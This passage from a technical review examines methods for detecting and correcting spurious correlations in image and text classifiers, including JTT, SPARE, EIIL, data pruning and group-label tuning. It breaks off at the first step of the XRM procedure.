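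The whole comparison calls for caution because Joshi and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained only its last layer. The network was a ResNet-50 that had already learned from images and their captions through a method called CLIP, and it could not learn any new features of objects or scenes. The versions differed in how quickly the last layer came to use features that were already there.

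A slow shortcut can confuse a detector, but whether it does depends on the network as well as the dataset. When Joshi and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, SPARE reached 86.1% with the slow shortcut and 84.7% with the fast one, so the slow shortcut no longer hurt it. EIIL still did somewhat worse with the slow shortcut, at 83.1% against 86.7%. Both detectors beat balancing with the true groups, which reached 77.7% and 78.9%.

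### Two features learned at the same time

On some data, models do not learn the shortcut clearly earlier than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues built two such datasets, called hard staircase and hard Domino. In hard staircase, the shortcut is a staircase function of degree 10 and the core feature is one of degree 14, with α at 0.9 and 60,000 training examples. In hard Domino, the core feature is a cat or a dog and the shortcut is a truck or a car, with α at 0.95. The shortcut in the standard Domino images is a handwritten digit, which is much easier to recognize than a vehicle.

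The staircase data show most clearly why the two features can develop together. As in the easier staircase data described earlier, the network can start learning each function from its first entry alone. Qiu and colleagues' formulas give a correlation with the label of about 0.20 for the shortcut's first entry and 0.21 for the core feature's, so the shortcut has no initial advantage.

The network then learns both staircases in parallel. The shortcut has fewer terms, so the network may finish learning it sooner, but by then it has also learned part of the core feature. That part already helps it predict the label, since the first entry of a staircase alone gives the right sign about 60% of the time. Knowing only part of a parity function doesn't help, which is why the network can fully learn a simple parity shortcut while its predictions still don't reflect the core feature at all.

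The same may be true of many natural features. Colour or outline might help the network a little in telling cats from dogs and trucks from cars, long before it can do either reliably. If so, it need not finish learning to distinguish the vehicles before it starts learning to distinguish the animals.

JTT and SPARE both did badly on these two datasets. Qiu and colleagues ran them on models stopped at different points in training, and the best Jaccard score stayed below 0.5. They then upsampled the examples on the best list from any stopping point and trained again. Worst-group accuracy was 0.42 on the hard staircase data and 0.53 on the hard Domino images, where guessing would give 0.5. Picking the best list requires the true group labels, so someone without them would probably do worse.

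Qiu and colleagues also compared several correction methods by core correlation, which measures how closely the network's answers follow the core feature. It ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. On test data with balanced groups, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the table also gives the corresponding accuracy in brackets. Besides JTT and SPARE, the table includes two versions of a method that selects individual examples using an early model. One version selects the examples with the highest cross-entropy loss, and the other those with the largest KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ.

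| Training | Hard staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Training data without the spurious correlation | 0.76 (88%) | 0.70 (85%) |
| Ordinary training with the correlation | 0.56 (78%) | 0.375 (69%) |
| JTT | 0.28 (64%) | 0.15 (58%) |
| SPARE | 0.15 (58%) | 0.02 (51%) |
| Selection by cross-entropy | −0.31 (35%) | −0.22 (39%) |
| Selection by KL divergence | 0.28 (64%) | 0 (50%) |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.62 (81%) | 0.55 (78%) |

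The first two rows show that a shortcut can do harm without being much simpler than the core feature. The shortcut lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by about 10 points on the hard staircase data and 16 on the hard Domino images, so a shortcut that a detector cannot find can still hurt accuracy.

More surprisingly, all four methods that depend on an early model produced a worse network than ordinary training did. Failure to find the minority would explain why they did not help, but not why they made the network worse.

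A likely explanation is that the early model's errors depend on both features. If the model has partly learned the core feature, its errors include many examples on which this partial knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Heavy training on those examples then teaches the network to reverse what it had correctly begun to learn. The negative core correlations in the table fit this explanation well, because a network that relied only on the shortcut, or on its reverse, would have a core correlation of zero.

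By contrast, refitting only the last layer on balanced data gave a higher core correlation than ordinary training on both datasets, much as it had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The balanced data provided a reliable way to tell the groups apart, which the other methods lacked.

Qiu and colleagues designed both datasets to be difficult for detectors, so the results cannot show how common such failures are. However, they report poor Jaccard scores and precision on all the real-world datasets they tested. They doubt that these methods help models learn core features much better on such data, and note that merely balancing the classes often gives comparable accuracy. This agrees with the earlier finding that much of JTT's success on Waterbirds comes from changing the class proportions.

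### A shortcut that most examples lack

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that points to one class or the other, but many shortcuts appear in only a fraction of the images. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs, selecting the training images so that 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. The network learned to rely on the glasses, and its accuracy on test images of women with glasses was far lower than that of a network trained on images without glasses.

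This correlation is very weak by the usual measure. If the two classes are the same size, a classifier that labeled every face with glasses "man" and all others "woman" would be right on 55% of the training images. At an α of 0.55, the strength condition would require the shortcut to be ten times as strong as the core feature to be learned first.

But α is an average over all images, so it doesn't show how reliable glasses are when they appear. In the training set, every face with glasses belongs to a man, while a face without them could belong to either class. A network can therefore rely on the face for most images and still treat glasses as near-certain evidence. The theoretical models described earlier don't cover this case, because in them every example has a shortcut that favours one of the classes.

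Such a network gives a detector little evidence of the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim measured the difficulty of each training image as the distance, early in training, between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Men with glasses were spread evenly across the easy and hard images, even when half of all the men wore glasses (α = 0.75). In the standard CelebA task, where the label is hair colour, images with the shortcut are instead concentrated among the easy ones.

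To vary the shortcut's strength more precisely, Mulchandani and Kim used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew a vertical line through the middle of some training images of one class and all test images of another, then counted how many of those test images the network assigned to the first class. With a strong version of the shortcut, the network misassigned 58.0% of them, and almost all the training images with the line were in the easier half of the training set. With a weak version, it misassigned 13.76%, and the training images with the line were spread evenly. The weak shortcut did much less harm, but early errors did not indicate which images contained it.

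The eyeglasses data pose another problem for methods that upweight examples. Waterbirds includes a minority of images that contradict its shortcut, such as waterbirds in front of forests. The eyeglasses training set has no equivalent images, which would be of women with glasses, so any positive weighting still leaves only men wearing glasses. Upweighting men without glasses could make glasses less useful overall for prediction, but only removing the men who wear them would eliminate the correlation completely.

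### Why a few hard examples do most of the damage

It isn't necessary to remove the glasses from every image, because some images contribute much more to the problem than others. Mulchandani and Kim showed this with another experiment on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the unaltered photographs and ranked the images of one class by their error early in training. They took this error as a measure of how hard the core feature was to recognize, since the images did not yet contain the line. They then added the line to just 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network.

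The new network misassigned nearly all the test images with a line when the line was in the 100 hardest images, but almost none when it was in the 100 easiest, even if the line was wide. For groups of 100 images between these extremes, reliance on the line grew faster and faster as the images got harder.

A simple explanation is that a picture that clearly shows a ship soon contributes little to the gradient, because the network learns to classify it correctly from the ship alone. If the ship is hard to make out, the error persists until the network finds another feature to use, and the line is the easiest one available.

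When the line was in the easiest images, the network relied on it during the first half of training and then stopped, whereas reliance stayed the same or grew in the second half when the line was in the hardest images. Early reliance on a shortcut therefore does not always cause lasting harm, and a detector that inspects the network early might flag a correlation that ordinary training would have overcome.

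Mulchandani and Kim found the same contrast in text. They removed all MultiNLI training examples with negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 remaining contradictions.

| Contradictions ending in "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

Adding "never" can change a sentence's meaning, so some of these test examples may now have the wrong labels. But all three networks faced this problem, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The figures contradict the stronger claim of Mulchandani and Kim that examples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations. Adding the word to the 100 easiest examples still led to a 12-point drop, although this was much smaller than the 66-point drop with the hardest.

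On the eyeglasses data, the researchers removed images instead of adding a shortcut. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, considerably improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest images did not help, even when 97% of the images of men with glasses were gone, so the hardest 3% were enough to keep the network relying on glasses.

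### Removing the hardest examples

These results suggest a remedy that does not require finding the shortcut. If the examples that contain the shortcut are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, the hardest part of the training set includes the few that cause most of the model's reliance on it. Mulchandani and Kim propose the following procedure.

1. Train a network for between one and ten epochs, depending on the dataset.
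2. Score every training example by the network's error at that point.
3. Remove the same proportion of the hardest examples from each class.
4. Train a new network on the rest.

Removing a small fraction of the training set in this way greatly raised accuracy on women with glasses. Pruning also worked on images from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes in which objects tend to appear in typical surroundings. Skis and dog sleds, for example, both often appear with snow, trees and people. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on 100 random images of skis and 59 images of dog sleds that showed few such surroundings. After ordinary training, the network mistook many dog sleds for skis, and pruning made this mistake much less common.

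They did not tune any settings for these tests, which is an advantage over most of the methods discussed so far. But anyone using the procedure still has to decide how many examples to remove, and cannot check that number on ordinary test images if those images rarely contain the shortcut in the wrong class.

More seriously, the procedure can backfire when the shortcut is strong. Examples with the shortcut are then easy for the early network, so the hardest examples are mostly from the minority. Removing the 420 images on the invented Waterbirds list would discard half the minority and raise α from 0.95 to 0.97.

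Mulchandani and Kim recognize this, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI they use the true group labels to remove hard examples only from groups that contain the shortcut. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. They describe the results as state of the art, but in their own comparison group DRO scores higher on MultiNLI, at 77.7%. More importantly, results that depend on group labels are not evidence of how well pruning works when the groups are unknown.

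JTT upweights the hardest examples, while pruning removes them. The network needs to train more often on these examples when the shortcut is strong, but when the shortcut is weak, they include the examples that teach it to the network. If JTT were applied to the eyeglasses data, its error list would probably include men whose faces are hard to classify, some of them with glasses, and upweighting them could make the network rely on glasses even more.

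Someone without group labels would therefore have to know how strong the shortcut is before choosing between the two. Mulchandani and Kim distinguish the two cases by how shortcut examples are distributed over the levels of difficulty, which nobody can plot without knowing which examples contain the shortcut. Some datasets also fall in between. In MultiNLI, almost half of the shortcut examples are in the easiest quarter of the training set, but 15% are in the hardest quarter.

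### Correlations in a handful of examples

A network can learn a shortcut from fewer examples than the 100 in these experiments. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to show Blair.

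To study such cases, the researchers added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in three standard datasets, each with at least 50,000 training images. The patterns included small shapes in a corner and random noise across the whole image. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold, such as 0.1 with ten classes. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to make this happen significantly more often. Models generally learned noise across the whole image more easily than a small shape.

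A simplified linear model shows how so few examples can be enough. Suppose that a share γ of the examples contain a pattern of size a, in a part of the input that otherwise contains only noise with variance σ². Suppose also that on these examples, the prediction from the core feature falls short of the label by an amount r. If the model then chooses its weight on the pattern to minimize squared error, adding the pattern to an input changes the output by

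r · γS/(1 + γS), where S = a²/σ².

The ratio S measures how clearly the pattern stands out from the noise. If S is 10,000, a pattern in one example out of a thousand changes the output by 0.91r, almost the full amount. If S is 100, the change is only 0.09r. A clear pattern can be rare and still have a large effect, because a weight on it adds almost no error on the examples that lack it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri also find, in their fuller analysis of linear regression, that when this ratio is large, the effect rises sharply as soon as the share of examples with the pattern exceeds zero.

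The factor r also helps explain the results on hard examples. When the core feature is hard to recognize, the prediction falls further short of the label, which leaves more error that the model can reduce by using the pattern.

Artificial patterns may stand out more than natural ones, so Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri repeated the test with photographs labelled for both the object and its setting, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed all images of one setting from the training set, then put back a few that showed a single class of object in that setting. If the only autumn pictures show aeroplanes, the network might mistake a bear in autumn for an aeroplane. Adding just ten such images, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased such errors in five of nine trials. A network can therefore learn a natural setting as a shortcut from very few examples, though less reliably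 than a bold artificial pattern.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal such shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, regardless of how many training images had a pattern, but accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop further once about 10 to 100 training images contained it. Early errors are unlikely to help much either. A shortcut found in ten images out of tens of thousands cannot dominate the network's predictions on the training set at any stage, so the errors would never divide the data into a majority and a minority.

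Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri therefore looked for ways to weaken rare correlations without finding them first. Penalizing large weights and adding random noise to the training inputs both reduced the effect of the patterns with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Both results fit the linear model, since the penalty discourages large weights on features that few examples use, and the noise lowers S. Limiting the size of the gradient at each step did not help without also reducing accuracy. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective. None of the methods completely prevented the network from learning the patterns.

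## Can training data alone show which feature is the spurious one?

Most of the detectors described so far treat the feature that a network learns first, or relies on most, as the spurious one. The images and labels alone cannot confirm this. Suppose that 99% of the 3s in a training set are red and 99% of the 7s are blue. Colour is the shortcut if the task is to read digits, but the digit is the shortcut if the task is to sort the images by colour. The labels for the two tasks would match on 99% of the images. They would differ only on exceptions such as a blue 3, which belongs with the other 3s in the digit task and with the blue 7s in the colour task.

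If every label is correct, these few images show which feature is spurious, because only the core feature matches the label on all of them. But if some labels may be wrong, a blue 3 labelled "3" could be a correctly labelled image in a digit task or a mislabelled one in a colour task.

### An impossibility theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, make this precise with the two-class Colored MNIST. In the training data, the digit agrees with the label on 75% of images and the colour on 85%. Two different histories could have produced these figures:

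- The digit defines the label, but 25% of the labels are wrong. The colour then matches the label on 80% of images in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- The colour defines the label, but 15% of the labels are wrong. The digit then matches the label on 80% of images in one half and 70% in the other.

In both histories, both features match the label on 63.75% of images, only the digit matches on 11.25%, only the colour on 21.25%, and neither on 3.75%. A method that receives only images and labels gets the same data either way, so it has no basis for choosing the digit in one case and the colour in the other.

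Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested each model on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Digit task, colour shortcut | Colour task, digit shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
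| Invariant training, with the two halves marked | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL relied on the digit in both tasks. That was the right feature only for the first task, and EIIL did very badly on the second. Only the method trained with information about which half each image came from did well on both.

The theorem extends this to other data. Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the label and prove that for any process that generates inputs and labels, another process generates exactly the same distribution, but with at least one of the original spurious features as a core feature.

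The proof swaps the roles of the two features, which Waterbirds can illustrate. The real training set's four group sizes would be the same if someone had chosen the backgrounds first, labelled 85% of the water backgrounds "waterbird" and 98% of the land backgrounds "landbird", and then pasted in whichever bird the label named. In this version, the task is to recognise backgrounds, the bird is the shortcut, and 240 labels are wrong. More data of the same kind could not rule this version out, and people reject it because they know what "waterbird" means.

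The theorem allows one version to be more plausible than the other. Anyone who assumes that the core feature always agrees with the label can reject the second version of Waterbirds, but this is an assumption about where the labels came from. It is false for the two-class Colored MNIST, and it gives no way to choose between the halves of the original Domino images, because both predict the label perfectly.

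### Information that breaks the tie

Marking the two halves of the data helps because the core feature's relation to the label is the same in both. In the first history, the digit matches the label on 75% of images in each half, while the colour's match rate differs between the halves. In the second, the colour matches the label on 85% of images in each half, while the digit's match rate differs.

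Lin and colleagues show that another variable, such as the time or place of a photograph, can replace these marks if it meets two conditions. The variable must not help predict the label once the core feature is known. For every spurious feature, there must also be a way to split the data by this variable so that the feature's relation to the label differs between the groups. Within their framework, both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient.

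Splits based on the training examples and their labels break the first condition. For instance, dividing images by label makes even the core feature relate differently to the label in each part. EIIL has the same problem because it can assign each example to any environment.

The extra variable also has to be informative enough. In one experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles, and gender was the shortcut. ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, and using one other annotation as the extra variable did not change it. Using seven, including age and eyeglasses, raised it to 67.3%.

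Another way to choose between the features is to assume that the simpler one is spurious. This simplicity assumption identifies the spurious feature correctly in the digit task but not in the colour task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore call it task-specific in *Let Samples Speak*, though their own method also relies on an assumption, that the spurious feature is strong.

Which feature is spurious depends on what someone wants the classifier to do. The metal token in a chest X-ray is a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia, but it would be a good feature for sorting scans by hospital. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Very few of the papers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether the correlation was relevant to the task, would hold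 on new data, resembled what a person would use, or could cause harm.

### What a detector flags when the core feature is easier

Nam and colleagues' swap of digit and colour, described earlier, gives the simplicity assumption some support. They repeated it with CIFAR-10 photographs altered by corruptions such as blur, where each class of object usually had its own corruption. With α at 0.99, a network trained to name the object scored 22.7% on test images without the correlation, compared with 80.0% for one trained on uncorrelated data. A network trained to name the corruption scored 98.3%, compared with 99.6%. Nam and colleagues call a correlation malignant if it lowers accuracy on such test images and benign if it does not.

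When a correlation is benign, an early network gets most minority examples right. Its remaining errors are on examples with an unclear core feature, a rare class or a wrong label. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset the size of Waterbirds are wrong, spread evenly over the groups, and the early network uses only the core feature. Its errors are then the roughly 240 mislabelled images. About 12 of these belong to the minority, no more than in a random sample of the same size.

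*NeuronTune* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that more than half the errors within a class are minority examples. The proof assumes that α is above 3/4, the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut, and the model rarely misclassifies majority examples.

### How wrong labels contaminate the list

Wrong labels cause false flags even when the early network relies entirely on the shortcut. If each label in a two-class dataset is wrong with probability η, such a network misclassifies majority examples with wrong labels, which make up a share αη of the data, and minority examples with correct labels, which make up a share (1 − α)(1 − η). For α = 0.95, this gives the following.

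| Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 32% | 90% |
| 30% | 11% | 70% |

Precision falls to one half when wrong labels are as common as minority examples. Upweighting then increases the influence of the wrong labels. If 5% of labels were wrong and the upweighting factor were 19, which would balance a clean version of Waterbirds, a third of the total weight in the second round would fall on mislabeled examples.

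Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, measured the effect on ten-class Colored MNIST, with α at 0.99 and each label having a 10% chance of being replaced at random. The training set had about 540 minority images and nearly 5,000 wrong labels. Accuracy on test images without the correlation was 39.2% for ordinary training, 29.9% for Learning from Failure and 24.5% for EIIL. JTT raised it to 63.2%, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs all three methods did slightly worse than ordinary training.

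Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem. The cleaning methods Ahn and Yun tried removed most of the wrong labels, but they also removed many minority examples, because both are hard to learn. Ahn and Yun's own method scores each image by how uncertain a deliberately biased network is about it, without comparing the prediction with the label. It reached 91.8% on Colored MNIST, but it still assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

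*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports less severe results. Of the methods tested on coloured digits with random label errors, only Learning from Failure collapsed. But all training images of a class had the same colour, and the test images came from the same distribution, so a network could do well by using colour alone. The experiment therefore shows that the other methods tolerate noise, but it does not show whether they still correct for a shortcut.

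In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AFR on Waterbirds. AFR refits a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% with the original labels to 58.7% with 10% of labels flipped and 52.9% with 30%. Group DRO, which had the true groups, also fell, from 90.6% to 52.2%, so faulty detection can't be the whole explanation. Jo and colleagues note that some images in the original Waterbirds dataset are mislabelled.

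Jo and colleagues also confined the wrong labels to the minority groups. A method that corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours then fell from 88.1% at a noise rate of 10% to 7.5% at 60%. At 60%, the background matches the given label on most images where bird and background disagree, so the bird looks like the spurious feature if only the training data are considered. Their own method still reached 78.3%, but it uses a validation set with clean labels and known groups, which provides the information missing from the training data.

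### Can a harder shortcut be ignored?

A defender of these detectors could reply that their failures don't matter, because a network will not rely on a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the core feature. The swaps by Nam and colleagues support this, as do most of the stacked-picture experiments described earlier.

Even if the reply is right that a detector can safely miss a harmless shortcut, false flags can still do damage. In Lin and colleagues' colour task, ordinary training scored 80.1%, while EIIL scored 17.8%. Without group labels, nobody can tell beforehand whether the correlation is harmless.

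The word "harmless" is also approximate. In the corruption task, the correlation roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 0.4% to 1.7%. In the colour task, the digit was harder to learn and less predictive than the colour, yet ordinary training scored five points below a network that used colour alone. Earlier sections described larger losses from shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature, and harm from shortcuts with a weak signal.

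Noise in the labels can explain part of this. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, study a linear network that predicts a number from a core feature and a shortcut. Let η_c² be the variance of the noise in the label given the core feature, and ηₛ² the variance of the noise in the shortcut. The loss is smallest when the core feature gets a share

ηₛ²/(η_c² + ηₛ²)

of the weight and the shortcut gets the rest. If the two variances are equal, each feature gets half, even though neither is more complex than the other. A shortcut can thus attract weight simply because it adds information that a noisy core feature lacks.

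The formula assumes unlimited data. It gives the shortcut no weight when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so it can't explain why networks rely on backgrounds in Waterbirds, where the bird nearly always determines the label.

### Reliance on a shortcut when the core feature is perfect

Two papers explain such cases through the margins of the training examples. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent with the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights, measured by Euclidean length, that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

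In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study tasks in which the core feature fully predicts the label and a linear boundary is enough to use it. In their experiments on handwritten digits, separating more images required larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many majority examples and the core feature mainly for the few minority ones.

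Let r be the length of the weights needed to separate the minority by the core feature alone, divided by the length needed to separate all the examples that way. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, its weight wₛ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ wₛ ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the shortcut lowers a majority example's margin by 2wₛ, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified if wₛ is above 0.5. The lower bound on wₛ guarantees this when r is below 1/16. When r is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not use the shortcut.

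The same paper describes a second cause, which can lead a model to use the shortcut even when r would not. In the simplest case, the core feature and the shortcut are two numbers of equal size, and only the core feature always matches the label. The max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, but a model trained by gradient descent starts relying on it early, and this reliance fades very slowly. The shortcut's share of the output shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is training time, so halving its share at t = 1,000 requires training until t = 1,000,000.

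Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect in neural networks by repeating the majority images in a balanced training set until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Repetition adds no new images and doesn't change the max-margin solution, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

A classifier can rely on the shortcut in this way without making errors. In the two-number case, every example raises the core weight, while minority examples lower the shortcut's weight, so the core weight stays larger and the classifier remains correct on both groups. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of the max-margin result in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They point out that a classifier can give the shortcut positive weight and still have perfect test accuracy.

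Puli and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that also contain many random entries. The max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on a perfect core feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance. It fits the minority examples in the training set by memorizing their random entries. In an experiment with 1,000 examples of 300 entries each and α = 0.9, a linear model reached 100% training accuracy but only about 30% on new minority examples. The model had fewer weights than examples, so excess parameters cannot explain the failure.

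Evidence from real data fits this explanation. Puli and colleagues trained networks with four losses that discourage very large margins. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 75.9% and 80.5% with these losses, compared with 70.8% with ordinary training.

But the theorem requires a shortcut that is large enough, and the one in the experiment was ten times the size of the core feature. Both features are linear, so the shortcut is no simpler if simplicity means the number of linear pieces. Measured by the strength condition, however, it has an 80-fold advantage at the start of training, so a detector based on early errors should find it. The max-margin results therefore refute the defence only if "easier" refers just to the shape of the decision boundary. If "easier" also covers feature size, the stronger evidence against the defence comes from noisy labels and from shortcuts nearly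 as complex as the core feature.

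## How much do these methods depend on group labels for tuning?

Images and class labels alone are not enough to determine which feature is spurious, so a detector needs an assumption or extra information to succeed. In most published results, some of that information comes from group labels in the validation set, the held-out examples used to compare settings. Researchers describe these methods as working without group labels because the training set has none.

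JTT, a typical case, requires choosing the upweighting factor, the number of epochs for the first network (which affects how many examples end up on the error list), and ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Liu and colleagues chose the combination whose final model had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They point out that a factor of 1 turns JTT back into ERM, so with a large enough validation set JTT should do at least as well as ERM. That safeguard depends on the group labels, because without them nobody could see that a larger factor was lowering worst-group accuracy.

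### Tuning without the labels

Liu and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires only class labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with groups | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with groups | CelebA, tuned without |
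|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |

ERM tuned with group labels reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, more than any of these methods did without those labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization (a smaller penalty on large weights) and longer training. Both help a network fit its training set, which leaves fewer errors for a detector to use.

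JTT does not need many validation labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the set (993 images). But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups. A small validation set therefore takes much less work to annotate, but it doesn't help anyone discover an unknown shortcut.

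Methods that use group labels in training also depend on them for tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets, first with settings chosen using group labels in the validation set, then with settings chosen by average validation accuracy.

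| Method | Group labels in training? | Tuned with groups | Tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO with group labels for the whole training set but none for validation scored eight points below ERM with group labels for validation only. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group information matters more for choosing a model than for training it. JTT beat ERM by 0.6 points with validation group labels but trailed it by 3.5 points without them.

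### Class balancing as a baseline

Class reweighting draws training examples so that every class is equally common in an average batch. It uses no reference model and does not try to find the minority, yet it scored 2.1 points higher than JTT on average and took about half as long per epoch. Most of that lead comes from CelebA, where JTT's results varied widely between runs. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about half a point of each other.

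Balancing the classes doesn't weaken the correlation on Waterbirds, because α is about 0.95 in each class before and after. Class reweighting still reached 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for JTT. ERM reached 85.5% in the same experiments, far above the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported. Much of JTT's published advantage on Waterbirds may therefore reflect how thoroughly researchers tuned the baseline.

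Class balancing can hurt performance. Class subsampling, which discards examples until every class is the size of the smallest, reached 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below ERM.

### The cost of choosing settings

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods and ERM on five image datasets. Even within the recommended ranges, the worst settings gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave. A method that reaches 80% with the best settings might score 24% or less with the worst. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, careful tuning raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 23 points over earlier published results for the same methods.

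According to Joshi and colleagues, tuning takes about 100 times as much compute for methods that guess groups as for other methods, because each candidate setting requires guessing the groups, training a second model on them and evaluating that model. They propose skipping the second training run and scoring the guessed groups by how accurately the detector separates majority from minority examples in the validation set. This score correlated well with final worst-group accuracy on three datasets, though less strongly for SPARE.

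The shortcut saves computing time but still requires a validation set with group labels. It may also work less well when classes differ in size. All three datasets in that test have classes of equal size, whereas on Waterbirds JTT benefited from wrongly flagging examples in the rarer class.

Anyone who has such labels can also use them more directly, by refitting the last layer of an ERM network on group-balanced validation images. Joshi and colleagues found that this gave higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and EIIL on all five datasets, and higher than SPARE on all but Waterbirds. On CelebA, refitting reached 89.1%, compared with 86.5% for SPARE and 81.5% for JTT. A detector that needs these labels for tuning therefore competes with a simpler method that uses the same labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that relying on these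 labels defeats the purpose of a detector.

### Why theory does not supply the stopping time

A formula for the right stopping time would remove much of the need for tuning. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the right time to save JTT's first network is between the end of Phase I and the point when the core feature overtakes the shortcut. The length of Phase I grows only with log log d, where d is the number of input entries. This value rises from about 1.5 for 100 entries to 2.6 for a million, so the earliest good time to save the network depends little on input size.

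The end of the window is much harder to predict. It depends heavily on the minority share, which nobody knows without group labels, and on how much of the core feature the network represents when training starts, which is unknown for a pretrained network.

The right time to stop training also differs greatly between real datasets. For JTT's first network, Idrissi and colleagues tried 40 to 60 epochs on Waterbirds, 1 to 10 on CelebA and 1 or 2 on the text datasets. These ranges probably reflect earlier tuning with group labels. If so, searching within them uses information about the groups, even if the search itself uses no group labels.

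### Inspecting a few early epochs

On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used their theory to restrict SPARE's clustering epoch to the first one or two, whereas other methods may search from epoch 1 to epoch 60. They still needed group labels to choose within that range, because they picked the epoch at which SPARE's clusters had the highest recall on validation groups. SPARE's other main settings come from silhouette scores, which need no group labels.

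Yang and colleagues tuned SPARE without group labels on Restricted ImageNet by inspecting the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, especially those with many misclassified images. The green leaves behind the insects were clearly visible in the clusters at epoch 8, later than on the benchmarks because this network had not been pretrained. They tuned the competing detectors with background labels they added afterwards, which makes SPARE's higher recall more impressive.

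This procedure replaces the group labels with a person's judgement. It assumes that the shortcut shows up in the first few epochs and that someone looking at the images would recognise it. A person can easily spot leaves, but might miss a faint texture or a pattern of noise.

### Twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimization (XRM) to work without group labels at any stage. It uses the mistakes a network makes on examples it has not trained on. These mistakes can remain even after the network has memorized its training examples, so XRM does not depend on stopping training early.

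1. Divide the training set at random into two halves and train a separate network, or twin, on each.
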